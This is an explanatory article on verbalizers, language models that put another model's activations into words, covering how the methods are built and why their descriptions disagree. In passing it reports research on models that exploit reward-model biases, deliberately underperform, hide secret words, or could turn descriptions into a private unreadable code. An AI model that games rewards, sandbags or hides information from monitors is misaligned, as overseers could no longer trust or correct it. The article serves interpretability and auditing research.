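# Why different verbalizer models describe the same activation differently, and how to judge which description is correct

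## What is a verbalizer, and how does it turn an activation into words?

A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation, a vector of numbers from inside another language model, and writes in ordinary language what the vector encodes. The model the activation comes from is called the target model, and the verbalizer's text is called a description. Verbalizers are used in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a verbalizer while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

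Different verbalizers can describe the same activation differently, and there is usually no known correct description to check them against. The descriptions differ partly because researchers give verbalizers different inputs and reward them for different things. Most research on verbalizers dates from September 2025 or later, and much of it consists of preprints on small open models, often with a single trained verbalizer per experiment.

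### What an activation is

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network (the "MLP") then processes each position by itself. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write the update for layer $\ell$ as

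$$\hat{h}^{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}) + h^{\ell-1}, \qquad h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat{h}^{\ell}) + \hat{h}^{\ell},$$

where MSA stands for the attention part. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. An activation $h_i^{\ell}$ is the state of that sum at one token position $i$ after one layer $\ell$. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, for example, belongs to a verbalizer for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and specifies the residual stream as it leaves the 20th block. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

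Suppose a text about Korean history breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". The activation at "Jos" has to support a good guess at what follows, so it presumably carries information about the unfinished name, the Joseon dynasty and the style of historical chronicles. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the activation cannot contain anything from later in the text.

Nobody can read what an activation represents directly from its numbers. The numbers are unlabeled, and the network usually spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the study of such distributed representations back to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986. One shortcut, the logit lens, applies the model's final conversion step to an activation from an earlier layer. The result is readable, but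 it is only a list of likely next tokens.

Researchers use two older tools to check verbalizers. The first is a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is positive in tone. Each new property needs a new probe.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary learned from many activations. The vectors have no names, so a person or another model labels each one afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

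### Putting the vector into an untrained model

A language model takes tokens as input, and no token exists for an arbitrary vector. But the model turns its prompt into vectors, and all verbalizers rely on the fact that a researcher can overwrite or alter one of them. The prompt contains a placeholder token, the researcher inserts the activation at its position, and the model then writes text as though the placeholder meant whatever the activation encodes.

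In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) did this with models that nobody had trained for the job. They run the target model on a source text and save one activation, $h_i^{\ell}$. Then they run a second prompt, such as a few examples of a word repeated after itself, followed by a question mark. At a chosen layer, they replace the vector at the question mark with $f(h_i^{\ell})$ and let the computation continue. The function $f$ can leave the vector unchanged if the same model runs both prompts. If a different model runs the second prompt, $f$ is typically a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that translates one model's vectors into the other's.

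The second prompt determines the kind of answer. "Tell me facts about X" elicits what the vector encodes about an entity, while "The capital of X is" elicits one fact. In one example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues take activations from the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The text generated from the first of these layers is about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only at later layers about Alexander.

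They also state a limit that applies to all verbalizers. Moving the vector into a new prompt ensures that nothing else from the source text is carried over, but the layers after the insertion point can add information of their own. The method therefore shows that a fact can be recovered from the activation *with the help of* later computation, which is weaker evidence than showing that the activation stores the fact.

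SelfIE is a close relative. Chen and colleagues started from the observation that a chat model can summarize a message in its prompt, and they put the activation where the message would be. In most of their experiments, on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, they repeat the placeholder five times, overwrite all five copies at layer 3, and start the model's reply with a promise to summarize the message. The model then tends to run on. A text might read "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when the activation held only "Mount Everest" and the rest followed from ordinary word prediction. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues score each token $t_i$ of the description by how much the inserted activation $h$ raised its probability, given the prompt $I$ and the tokens already written:

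$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

A score near zero means that the token would have been about as likely without the activation.

Chen and colleagues hypothesize that a vector from a late layer can make sense at layer 3 because every layer adds to the same running sum, so all layers may share roughly one code. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, consider untrained methods brittle because activations from middle layers have a different statistical distribution from the vectors that a model normally receives at its input. Even a single untrained verbalizer can produce dozens of descriptions of one activation, depending on the layer where the activation is inserted. According to *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026), researchers usually run Patchscopes by patching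 one activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn and collecting one text per layer. They count an answer as correct if any of the texts contains it.

### Training on questions with known answers

To remedy this, Pan and colleagues proposed training the verbalizer, in a paper first posted in December 2024. Training requires activations paired with correct answers, but nobody can look up what an activation encodes, so they set the answer in advance by putting an instruction before an ordinary request ("Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?"). They save the target model's activations and have a stronger model, OpenAI's o1-preview, write questions and answers about the behaviour that the instruction calls for. For example, if the question is how the assistant will speak, the correct answer is "Like a pirate".

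The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. It receives the activations, followed by a question, and training raises the log-probability of the known answer. Pan and colleagues read activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and insert them at layer 0 of the verbalizer, so all of the verbalizer's layers can process them. Their dataset has 16,732 items: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about information given in the context.

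If the verbalizer receives the activations at the words "you are a pirate", it can do this task just by recovering those words. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes leave these activations out and give the verbalizer only the ones from the request about the sky. The request doesn't mention a pirate, but attention has carried some trace of the instruction into its activations.

The answer key records the instruction given to the target model, which the model does not always follow. Pan and colleagues noticed this, so they worded the instruction more forcefully and, for part of the data, had a more capable model write the whole dialogue. In those dialogues, the target model only processes a pirate's reply that the other model wrote.

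Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training in the hope of a general-purpose question answerer. Their prompt gives the layer number, then one placeholder per activation, then any question in plain language. They *add* the activation $v_i$ to the vector $h_i$ at the placeholder, just after the verbalizer's second layer, because replacing it outright had made the vectors grow excessively during training:

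$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \cdot \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

Dividing by $\|v_i\|$ lets the formula rescale each activation to the size of the vector it is added to. Activations from different layers therefore have comparable strength, but an Activation Oracle receives only each activation's direction, without its original length.

Karvonen and colleagues train on about a million examples of three kinds:

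- the system-prompt questions from Pan and colleagues;
- seven existing classification datasets, recast as yes-or-no questions such as whether a sentiment is positive;
- a prediction task in which the verbalizer gets the activations of 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and has to produce the 1 to 20 tokens that come just before or just after them.

The prediction task needs no human labels because the tokens to predict are already in the text. When the task is to predict the preceding tokens, the verbalizer learns to recover the target model's input, which people can later mistake for insight into the model.

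The training activations come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. The verbalizer learns on the ordinary version of that model, and researchers then apply it without further training to fine-tuned versions, such as one trained to keep a secret. Anthropic's summary of the work describes the hope that Activation Oracles could serve as probes "on demand", with a written question in place of a new training run. But a linear probe does little more than detect a direction in the vector, whereas an Activation Oracle is a full language model with its own knowledge of the world, and its training rewards a correct answer however it was reached.

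### Training a verbalizer and a reconstructor together

Supervised training can only cover questions whose answers someone can determine. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't need those answers. An NLA consists of a verbalizer, which turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor, which is trained to reproduce $h$ from $z$ alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the text must have contained some information about the activation. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

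The verbalizer and the reconstructor both have the architecture of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that contains no question, with the activation in place of one special token. NLA training first scales all activations to length 1, so the verbalizer's input has to be scaled up again by a constant. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer, which is much larger than the length of a normal token vector. They suspect that the verbalizer's early layers change a large vector less, but they haven't studied this closely. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt and applies a learned affine map to its vector at the last token.

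The two models share one loss, the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\,\right].$$

Here $AV$ ("activation verbalizer") and $AR$ ("activation reconstructor") are the two models, and the averages are taken over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The reward is the negative of this squared distance, so it is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a vector at right angles to the original, and −4 for one that points the opposite way (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

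Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. To take invented numbers, if activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.6 from their mean and the reconstructions miss by 0.18, the FVE is $1 - 0.18/0.6 = 0.7$. The score describes a whole set of activations. An FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. Researchers often treat good reconstruction as a sign that a description is faithful, meaning true to what the target model represents, an inference that *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) and other papers contest.

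A plain copy of the target model has never received a mid-layer activation as input, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it writes nonsense when given one. They therefore begin training with a supervised warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points, save the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize each snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

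Claude never receives the activation. It is prompted to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words, and encouraged to imagine what the model "must be 'thinking about'". For the snippet that ends in "Jos", Claude's first point is that the dynasty's name needs completing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. The warm start typically gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the style of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs under topic headings, persists through the rest of training.

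Reinforcement learning then takes over and the summaries drop out. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of activations from a large body of text.
2. Let the verbalizer write several descriptions of each one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a reimplementation on the open model Qwen3-8B, uses eight.
3. Let the reconstructor rebuild the activation from each description, and score the description by how close the result comes.
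4. Make the descriptions that beat their group's average more probable, and those that fall short less probable. This is the method known as GRPO, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use for their open models.
5. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression so that it does better on the same descriptions.

The loss does not require $z$ to be readable or its meaning to relate to $h$. The two models could end up using gibberish as a private code for the information. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE rose. The warm start guards against this, as does a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In reinforcement learning on language models, such a penalty usually keeps the model near the version that began the stage, which here already writes fluent English.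 *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) includes the penalty in the standard recipe. The penalty acts on the wording and does not depend on whether the wording is true.

The verbalizer could also earn reward by copying the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do see some verbatim quotation, but a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the source texts have more, so a full copy cannot fit.

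FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning stage raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. An Activation Oracle for the much smaller Qwen3-8B needed ten processor-hours. The computation needed to train an NLA is probably one reason why so many experiments use only one. Many use the NLAs that Anthropic released. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, offer two of these through the public website Neuronpedia.

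A finished description is several short paragraphs long and makes many claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show one for Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model has to follow with a rhyme. The description repeatedly mentions a rabbit before the model has written the word. It also quotes a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer, which appears nowhere in the prompt. In training, the description would receive a single reward as a whole, so these two claims would not be scored separately.

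| Design | What the verbalizer receives | What training rewards | Does training check a claim against the target model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | Usually one activation, inside a prompt to repeat, complete or summarize | Nothing: the verbalizer has no training for the task | No |
| LatentQA, Activation Oracles | One or more activations and a question | The known answer | Only indirectly: the answer key comes from instructions, labels or the source text, not from the model's internals |
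| NLA | One activation and a fixed prompt, with no question | A description from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation | Not claim by claim: the reward compares the rebuilt activation with the original and scores the whole text |

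## How much do verbalizers disagree, and what causes it?

*Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, a June 2026 blog post by Bai and six co-authors, compares three ways of putting a language model's internal state into words: an Activation Oracle, an NLA and self-report. In self-report, the target model answers a question about itself, with no activations inserted. The work is unfinished and covers only small open models.

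The first test measured evaluation awareness, or whether a model represents its current input as a test. Bai gave the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, 200 prompts each from a sycophancy benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning problems) and StrongReject (harmful requests). For self-report and the oracle, Bai used two multiple-choice questions, one on how likely the interaction was to be an evaluation and one on what kind of interaction it was. An answer of 60% or more to the first question counted as awareness. An NLA doesn't take questions, so a judge model looked for signs of awareness in its descriptions.

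Self-report showed the most evaluation awareness on all three benchmarks, while the oracle and the NLA stayed below 5%. It's hard to say which result is right. All 600 prompts come from benchmarks, but Qwen may not have represented that fact while it processed them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a direct question lets a model go back over the whole text and combine clues it had not combined before. They had found evaluation awareness in NLA descriptions of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and Bai suspects that model size explains part of the difference.

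For two other target models, Bai used oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released. The oracle reported more awareness than self-report did on Qwen3-8B but less on Gemma 2 9B, so neither method is consistently more sensitive.

The second test was predicting stories. Each model wrote stories from instructions such as "Write me a story about a lighthouse keeper", always choosing the most probable next token so that each instruction had exactly one story. GPT 5.4 mini then wrote questions about the story, such as how long it is, what the characters' names are, and whether the lighthouse is old. A method succeeds if its answer, given before the story exists, matches the story the model then writes.

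Training on such questions slightly improved both self-report and the oracle. The two scored similarly on Qwen2.5-7B, and trained self-report did best on Qwen3-8B, so inserting activations did not clearly help. Even an untrained copy of the model answered a fair share of the questions correctly with activations inserted, which suggests that some of the accuracy comes from ordinary guessing about stories.

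Bai collected the NLA's descriptions at every token of the instructions and had a judge model extract the predictions, excluding those that only restated the instruction. Of the remaining predictions, 60.8% came true in the stories. Bai does not report a chance level, which makes this number harder to interpret. A guess that a lighthouse story contains a storm, for example, will often be right even if the guesser never sees the activations.

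More than 95% of the benchmark questions had no answer in the NLA's text, so Bai also turned the NLA's predictions into questions for the other two methods. Self-report matched the story on 44.3% of these questions before training and 47.7% after. The copies with inserted activations matched it on 20.1% before training and 27.3% after.

These percentages compare each method with the finished story, not with the other methods, so they don't measure how often the methods disagree. Much of the difference is in what the methods cover. The NLA rarely contradicts the other methods on the benchmark questions because it rarely addresses those questions.

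Bai offers three explanations, which could all hold at once:

- The methods pick up different parts of one computation. Self-report draws on the model's complete run over the text, the oracle on activations from a middle layer, and the NLA on one token's activation at a time.
- They pick up different mechanisms behind the same behaviour, since models seem to solve some tasks with a collection of separate rules of thumb.
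- At least some of the descriptions have little to do with the underlying computation.

The methods differ in input, training data and objective at once, so the comparison can't show which of these causes the disagreement. Experiments that change one and hold the others fixed give better evidence.

### Training objective and training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied the training objective by giving some copies of Claude Opus 4.6 NLA training and others a simpler task, reproducing the 1 to 50 tokens before the activation. They then fine-tuned all of them on the same questions and answers from Pan and colleagues. The copies with NLA training all outperformed a copy fine-tuned only on the questions and answers, and the simpler task often worked about as well. But on one evaluation, the copies trained to reproduce tokens on the most sequences (two and three million) produced attempted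 reconstructions of the preceding text instead of answering the question. Such an answer would seem to disagree starkly with an NLA's description of the activation, but the difference would come entirely from the verbalizer's earlier training.

The mix of training questions also affects a verbalizer's answers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports on a verbalizer trained only on classification and summary questions. Its answers to factual questions scored 0.143 on BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer. Further training on factual questions alone raised this score to 0.366 but lowered the score on the original questions from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on all the questions together gave 0.361 on factual questions and 0.314 on the original ones. If a verbalizer doesn't mention a fact, it may just never have learned to answer that kind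 of question.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, consider the dataset from Pan and colleagues a likely cause of vague and invented answers, because activations often don't contain an easily recoverable answer to its questions, so the verbalizer learns to guess. For their replacement dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the target model's written-out reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

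Bauer and colleagues measured the effect on AObench, their own set of eleven tasks, which include naming a secret word and predicting whether the model is about to revise its reasoning. Using the new question dataset in Karvonen and colleagues' recipe, with no other change, raised the chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.310. Replacing web text with the target model's own reasoning in the token-prediction task raised it from 0.244 to 0.274. The new questions also made the oracle's answers more specific, and hallucinations at first became more frequent. Bauer and colleagues think this happened because specific claims give a judge more to mark as false. If so, a vague oracle can look more accurate than a specific one that extracts more from the same activation.

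In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that the source of the training activations can matter even when the questions stay the same. Their target models are copies of Qwen3-8B that play the game Taboo. Each copy has one secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), which it should use internally but never say. They trained one oracle on activations from the ordinary model and others on activations from the Taboo copies, using the same training data and procedure.

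Oracles trained on one copy, such as the "leaf" copy, did worst on that copy's own word. The results below are for copies that had learned to give hints and had seen only Taboo data during fine-tuning.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Oracle names the exact word | Oracle names the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
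| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

For copies that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, all oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

A linear probe on layer 33 of the fine-tuned oracles still identified the word far more often than the one in five expected by chance, so the word was still present in the computation. But when Bersia and Gaintseva converted the same activations into next-word probabilities, the word often ranked low. The suppression grew towards the later layers, and removing the oracle's fine-tuning from only layers 18 to 23 restored the word most. A probe and an oracle can therefore disagree about an activation because the information is present in the oracle but missing from its answer.

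It is less clear why an oracle would learn this. One plausible reason is that the secret word left a trace in the training activations regardless of the correct answer. The trace then didn't help predict answers, so the oracle may have learned to discount it.

Bersia and Gaintseva also made a copy with two secret words, leaf and moon. The "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. So two verbalizers with the same architecture and training questions named different words for the same activations, and both words were present. These experiments cover five words in one base model, and nobody knows yet whether such blind spots also form around less artificial secrets.

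### Layers, token positions and injection strength

Two verbalizers that seem to disagree about an activation have often received different vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs at two depths of a modified Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as preferring chocolate in recipes, and it exploited them. NLAs for a layer just before the network's midpoint came to mention reward models and sometimes named the Oxford study. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through frequently mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Earlier work with other methods had also failed to find the reward-model concept in the later layers, so both sets of descriptions may be accurate for their own layers.

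Bauer and colleagues measured how layer depth affects oracles for Qwen3-8B. Layer 22 scored slightly higher than layer 18 on AObench, by 0.025, and supplying layers 21 to 25 together raised the score by 0.05. Using several layers helped most on tasks about how a fine-tuned model differs from its original.

The number of token positions made a bigger difference. In one task, the oracle had to explain why the model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It needed about 20 activations to match Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. Hallucinations also fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied. This complicates comparisons with an NLA, which gets a single activation. If the oracle's answer includes something missing from the NLA's description, that information may have come from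 another token.

The strength at which the vector is injected also matters. Raising it barely changed the overall AObench score but improved the hallucination score from 79% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues suspect that language models tend to spread weight across many tokens, so a single placeholder needs a larger vector to dominate the answer. They also tried replacing the token's vector at a fixed scale, as NLAs do. On Qwen3-8B, every such run did clearly worse than adding the activation after the second layer, though they made no formal comparison. Two research teams could extract the same activation and get different numbers of invented details because they chose different injection strengths, which have nothing to do with what the target model represents.

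### Question wording, placeholder tokens and random sampling

An oracle's answer depends partly on the question it is asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. For a test about a model that deliberately underperforms, they tried "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an explanation, which the oracle can accept or elaborate on. An NLA gets no such cue, so the researchers put more weight on what it brings up unprompted.

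An oracle can still invent an answer that fits an open question. When the researchers asked one of their oracles about a response to a request for bypassing electronic locks, it claimed that users had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in the mind, which had nothing to do with the case. The researchers say such errors are harder to spot than an NLA's, because the answer at least fits the form of the question. They trained their oracles on only one narrow set of questions and answers, which probably made both problems worse.

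Verbalizers disagree on yes-or-no questions partly because they have different thresholds for answering "Yes". Bauer and colleagues noticed that oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question is. On a task about detecting sycophancy, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Bauer and colleagues then measured how strongly the oracle favoured "Yes" over "No". This margin separated sycophantic from ordinary responses well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic case gets a higher margin than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The oracle's accuracy was low because its cut-off between the two answers was in the wrong place. Two oracles could rank every case in the same order and still give opposite answers to many questions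 because their cut-offs differ. The AUC also changed much less than accuracy did when Bauer and colleagues reworded the question.

Some text in a description comes from the verbalizer's own prompt. Bai found that when the oracle for Qwen2.5-7B judged an interaction to be an evaluation, its explanation cited the "structured format" and the mention of a "specific layer". The user's message had neither. The oracle's own prompt contained a layer number and a row of question marks as placeholders, and the oracle had apparently described that prompt as if it were the target model's situation. Such leakage is an especially bad problem when testing for evaluation awareness, because an oracle prompt looks like an experiment. Bai's team had trained this oracle on a narrow set of tasks, and the problem did not appear in the released oracles with broader training.

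Finally, the same verbalizer can describe the same activation differently from one run to the next. An NLA's verbalizer, for example, samples each token from its predicted probabilities, so a second run gives a different text. Bauer and colleagues tested an oracle's consistency on the Taboo task by drawing ten answers per item, with the same activation and question each time, and accepting an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Only 19.4% of the items passed. The accepted answers were correct 94.3% of the time, against 46.6% without the filter. A comparison that takes one sample from each of two verbalizers will therefore count much of this randomness as a difference between methods.

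### When one model reads another model's activations

A verbalizer that did not start as a copy of the target model encodes information differently in its activations, and its vectors may even have a different number of dimensions. To test what happens when the models differ, Li and colleagues used Pan and colleagues' method to train Ministral-8B as a verbalizer on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, then compared it with a Llama verbalizer. The verbalizers answered questions about simple facts, such as a country's currency, and an answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

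| Question | Llama verbalizer, Llama activations | Ministral verbalizer, Llama activations |
|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The Llama scores are averages over layers 1 to 15, while the Ministral scores come from layer 15 alone. This hardly affects the comparison, because the Llama verbalizer still scores 0.78 on currencies at layer 15. Ministral scores 0.77 on the same question when it reads its own activations, so the problem is pairing it with Llama's activations rather than a general weakness as a verbalizer. Li and colleagues also tried Patchscopes with a learned affine map between the two models, but we can learn little from that comparison because even Llama scored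 only 0.04 to 0.22 on its own activations.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes a more successful design. An adapter, a small trained network, turns one activation into a series of vectors, which are placed before the question in the verbalizer's input. The first stage of training keeps the verbalizer frozen and trains the adapter to make it reproduce the source text, which is at most 64 tokens long. The second stage trains the adapter and a small set of weights added to the verbalizer on about 950,000 questions and answers. Every target model and layer needs its own adapter.

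With this method, a Qwen3-4B verbalizer reading Llama-3.1-8B reached a BERTScore of 0.369, close to the 0.379 of Llama reading itself. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was too small to detect. These scores are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who used different questions and a different measure. But leaving out the first training stage consistently made the results worse. Li and colleagues had no such stage, which may partly explain why Ministral failed.

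Verbalizers with similar average scores can still give different answers. By ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap in wording, Llama's own verbalizer beat the Qwen verbalizer on only 53.5% of examples, so the two evidently did well on different ones. The gap was most consistent on factual questions, where a small misalignment between the models can replace one entity with another.

The same work also tested the adapter and the verbalizer's added weights separately. Without the adapter's output, a verbalizer with the added weights did much better than an untrained one on classification-style questions, such as those about a text's tone. It had not received the activation, so it must have learned what answers to such questions usually look like. It remained much weaker on facts and summaries, where good scores required the adapter, and a randomly initialized adapter did not help. Two verbalizers can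 therefore disagree about a text's tone even if neither has taken much from the activation, because they may have learned different typical answers or may fill gaps from different background knowledge.

A failed translation is different from a rival reading. In a failed translation, the verbalizer has not extracted the relevant information, so its text is not evidence against another description. Ministral's 0.00 on currencies is an example. In a rival reading, both verbalizers have extracted something from the activation but report different things, as the "leaf" and "moon" oracles did.

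According to *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, poor alignment can produce fluent text unrelated to the input. Partial failures are harder to recognize. One source text reported that Syria had withdrawn security forces from several places in Lebanon, but the verbalizer wrote that Lebanese forces were moving into a refugee camp to stop an influx of Palestinians. Next to a correct description, this looks like another interpretation of the same event. Such errors were common. In samples of 50 answers to factual questions, two judge models passed 64% to 70% on topic but only 24% to 30% on detail.

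One basic check is to give the verbalizer activations from the same target model where the answer is known. Another is to see whether its text changes when the activation does. AObench includes a test of the second kind, which takes activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. If a verbalizer fails either check, its description shouldn't be used to settle the disagreement. A pass is less informative than a failure, because the oracles with blind spots could still name many of the other secret words. The known-answer check therefore has to include the concept that the two descriptions disagree about.

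## Can two different descriptions of one activation both be correct?

Yes, and they often are, because an activation encodes many things at once and two descriptions can report different ones. Whether two descriptions conflict depends on what each one claims and whether those claims are about the input text, the contents of the activation, or the target model's plans and beliefs.

### Why one activation has many true descriptions

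Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft from October 2026, treats truth as a relation between activations and descriptions. The relation $R$ is the set of all pairs $(h, c)$ in which description $c$ is true of activation $h$. It gives two further sets:

$$A(h) = \{c : (h, c) \in R\}, \qquad E(c) = \{h : (h, c) \in R\}.$$

$A(h)$ is the set of all descriptions that are true of the activation $h$, and $E(c)$ is the set of all activations that the description $c$ is true of. Both sets usually have many members, so no single description in an answer key could be the only correct one for $h$.

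Denamganaï considered using a probability distribution over descriptions instead. But if two descriptions each had a probability of one half, that could mean both are true, or that only one is and we don't know which.

$A(h)$ also contains everything that its members imply. If "the text names King Sejong" is true of an activation, then so are "the text names a king" and "the model is processing text". The last is true of every activation, so a verbalizer rewarded only for truth could write it every time.

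To rule out such empty descriptions, Denamganaï measures how much a description narrows things down. If $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations that $c$ is true of, its informativeness is

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each additional bit halves the number of activations that fit. Here is an invented example with 1,000 activations:

| Description | Activations it is true of | Informativeness |
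|---|---|---|
| The model is processing text | 1,000 | 0 bits |
| The text concerns a dynasty | 200 | about 2.3 bits |
| The text names King Sejong | 2 | about 9 bits |

When claims are independent, their bits add up. If half of the texts are questions, whatever their subject, then "the text is a question about a dynasty" carries about 3.3 bits, one more than "the text concerns a dynasty". But "the text concerns a dynasty" adds no bits to "the text names King Sejong" if both texts that name him concern his dynasty.

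A description's informativeness doesn't depend on whether it is true of the activation at hand. "The text names King Taejong" would also carry 9 bits if it were true of two other activations and false of this one. Rewarding informativeness alone therefore favours descriptions that are specific but made up, while rewarding truth alone favours uninformative ones. To combine the two, Denamganaï sets a verbalizer the goal of choosing the most informative description in $A(h)$.

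The number of bits a description carries also depends on the collection of activations. If every text came from a history of Korean dynasties, "the text concerns a dynasty" would carry no bits. Comparisons between verbalizers are therefore only fair if the verbalizers are tested on the same collection.

Nobody can list $A(h)$ for a real activation, so researchers estimate a description's truth and informativeness indirectly. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, for example, has separate measures for how much information can be recovered from a description and for whether the context supports its claims.

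### Which differences force a choice

We can sort pairs of descriptions by comparing the sets of activations they are true of.

| Relation | Example | Activations they are true of | Can both be correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The text names a king" and "A king's name appears in the text" | The same | Yes, and if one is correct, so is the other |
| Different parts | "The text concerns a dynasty" and "The text is written as a chronicle" | Overlapping | Yes |
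| Different levels of detail | "The text names a king" and "The text names King Sejong" | One set lies inside the other | Yes, and the general one is correct whenever the specific one is |
| Contradiction | "The user works in trademark compliance, not copyright" and "The user works in copyright compliance, not trademark" | No overlap | No |

Two different descriptions of one activation can both be correct unless they contradict each other, and the amount of wording they share is a poor guide to whether they do. In one of Denamganaï's examples, an NLA's description makes nine claims, including that the user's field is trademark compliance. Replacing "trademark" with "copyright" makes one of the claims false, while a paraphrase that changes four words leaves all nine true.

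When two descriptions contradict each other, at most one is correct, and both may be wrong, as they would be if the user worked in patent law. Refuting one description therefore doesn't establish the other. Denamganaï points out that one of two claims is guaranteed to be true only when they are exact negations, such as "the field is trademark compliance" and "the field is not trademark compliance".

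Most descriptions contain several claims, so they have to be compared claim by claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also takes this approach. Two descriptions could agree on eight claims and contradict each other on the ninth, and a verdict on either description as a whole would hide this.

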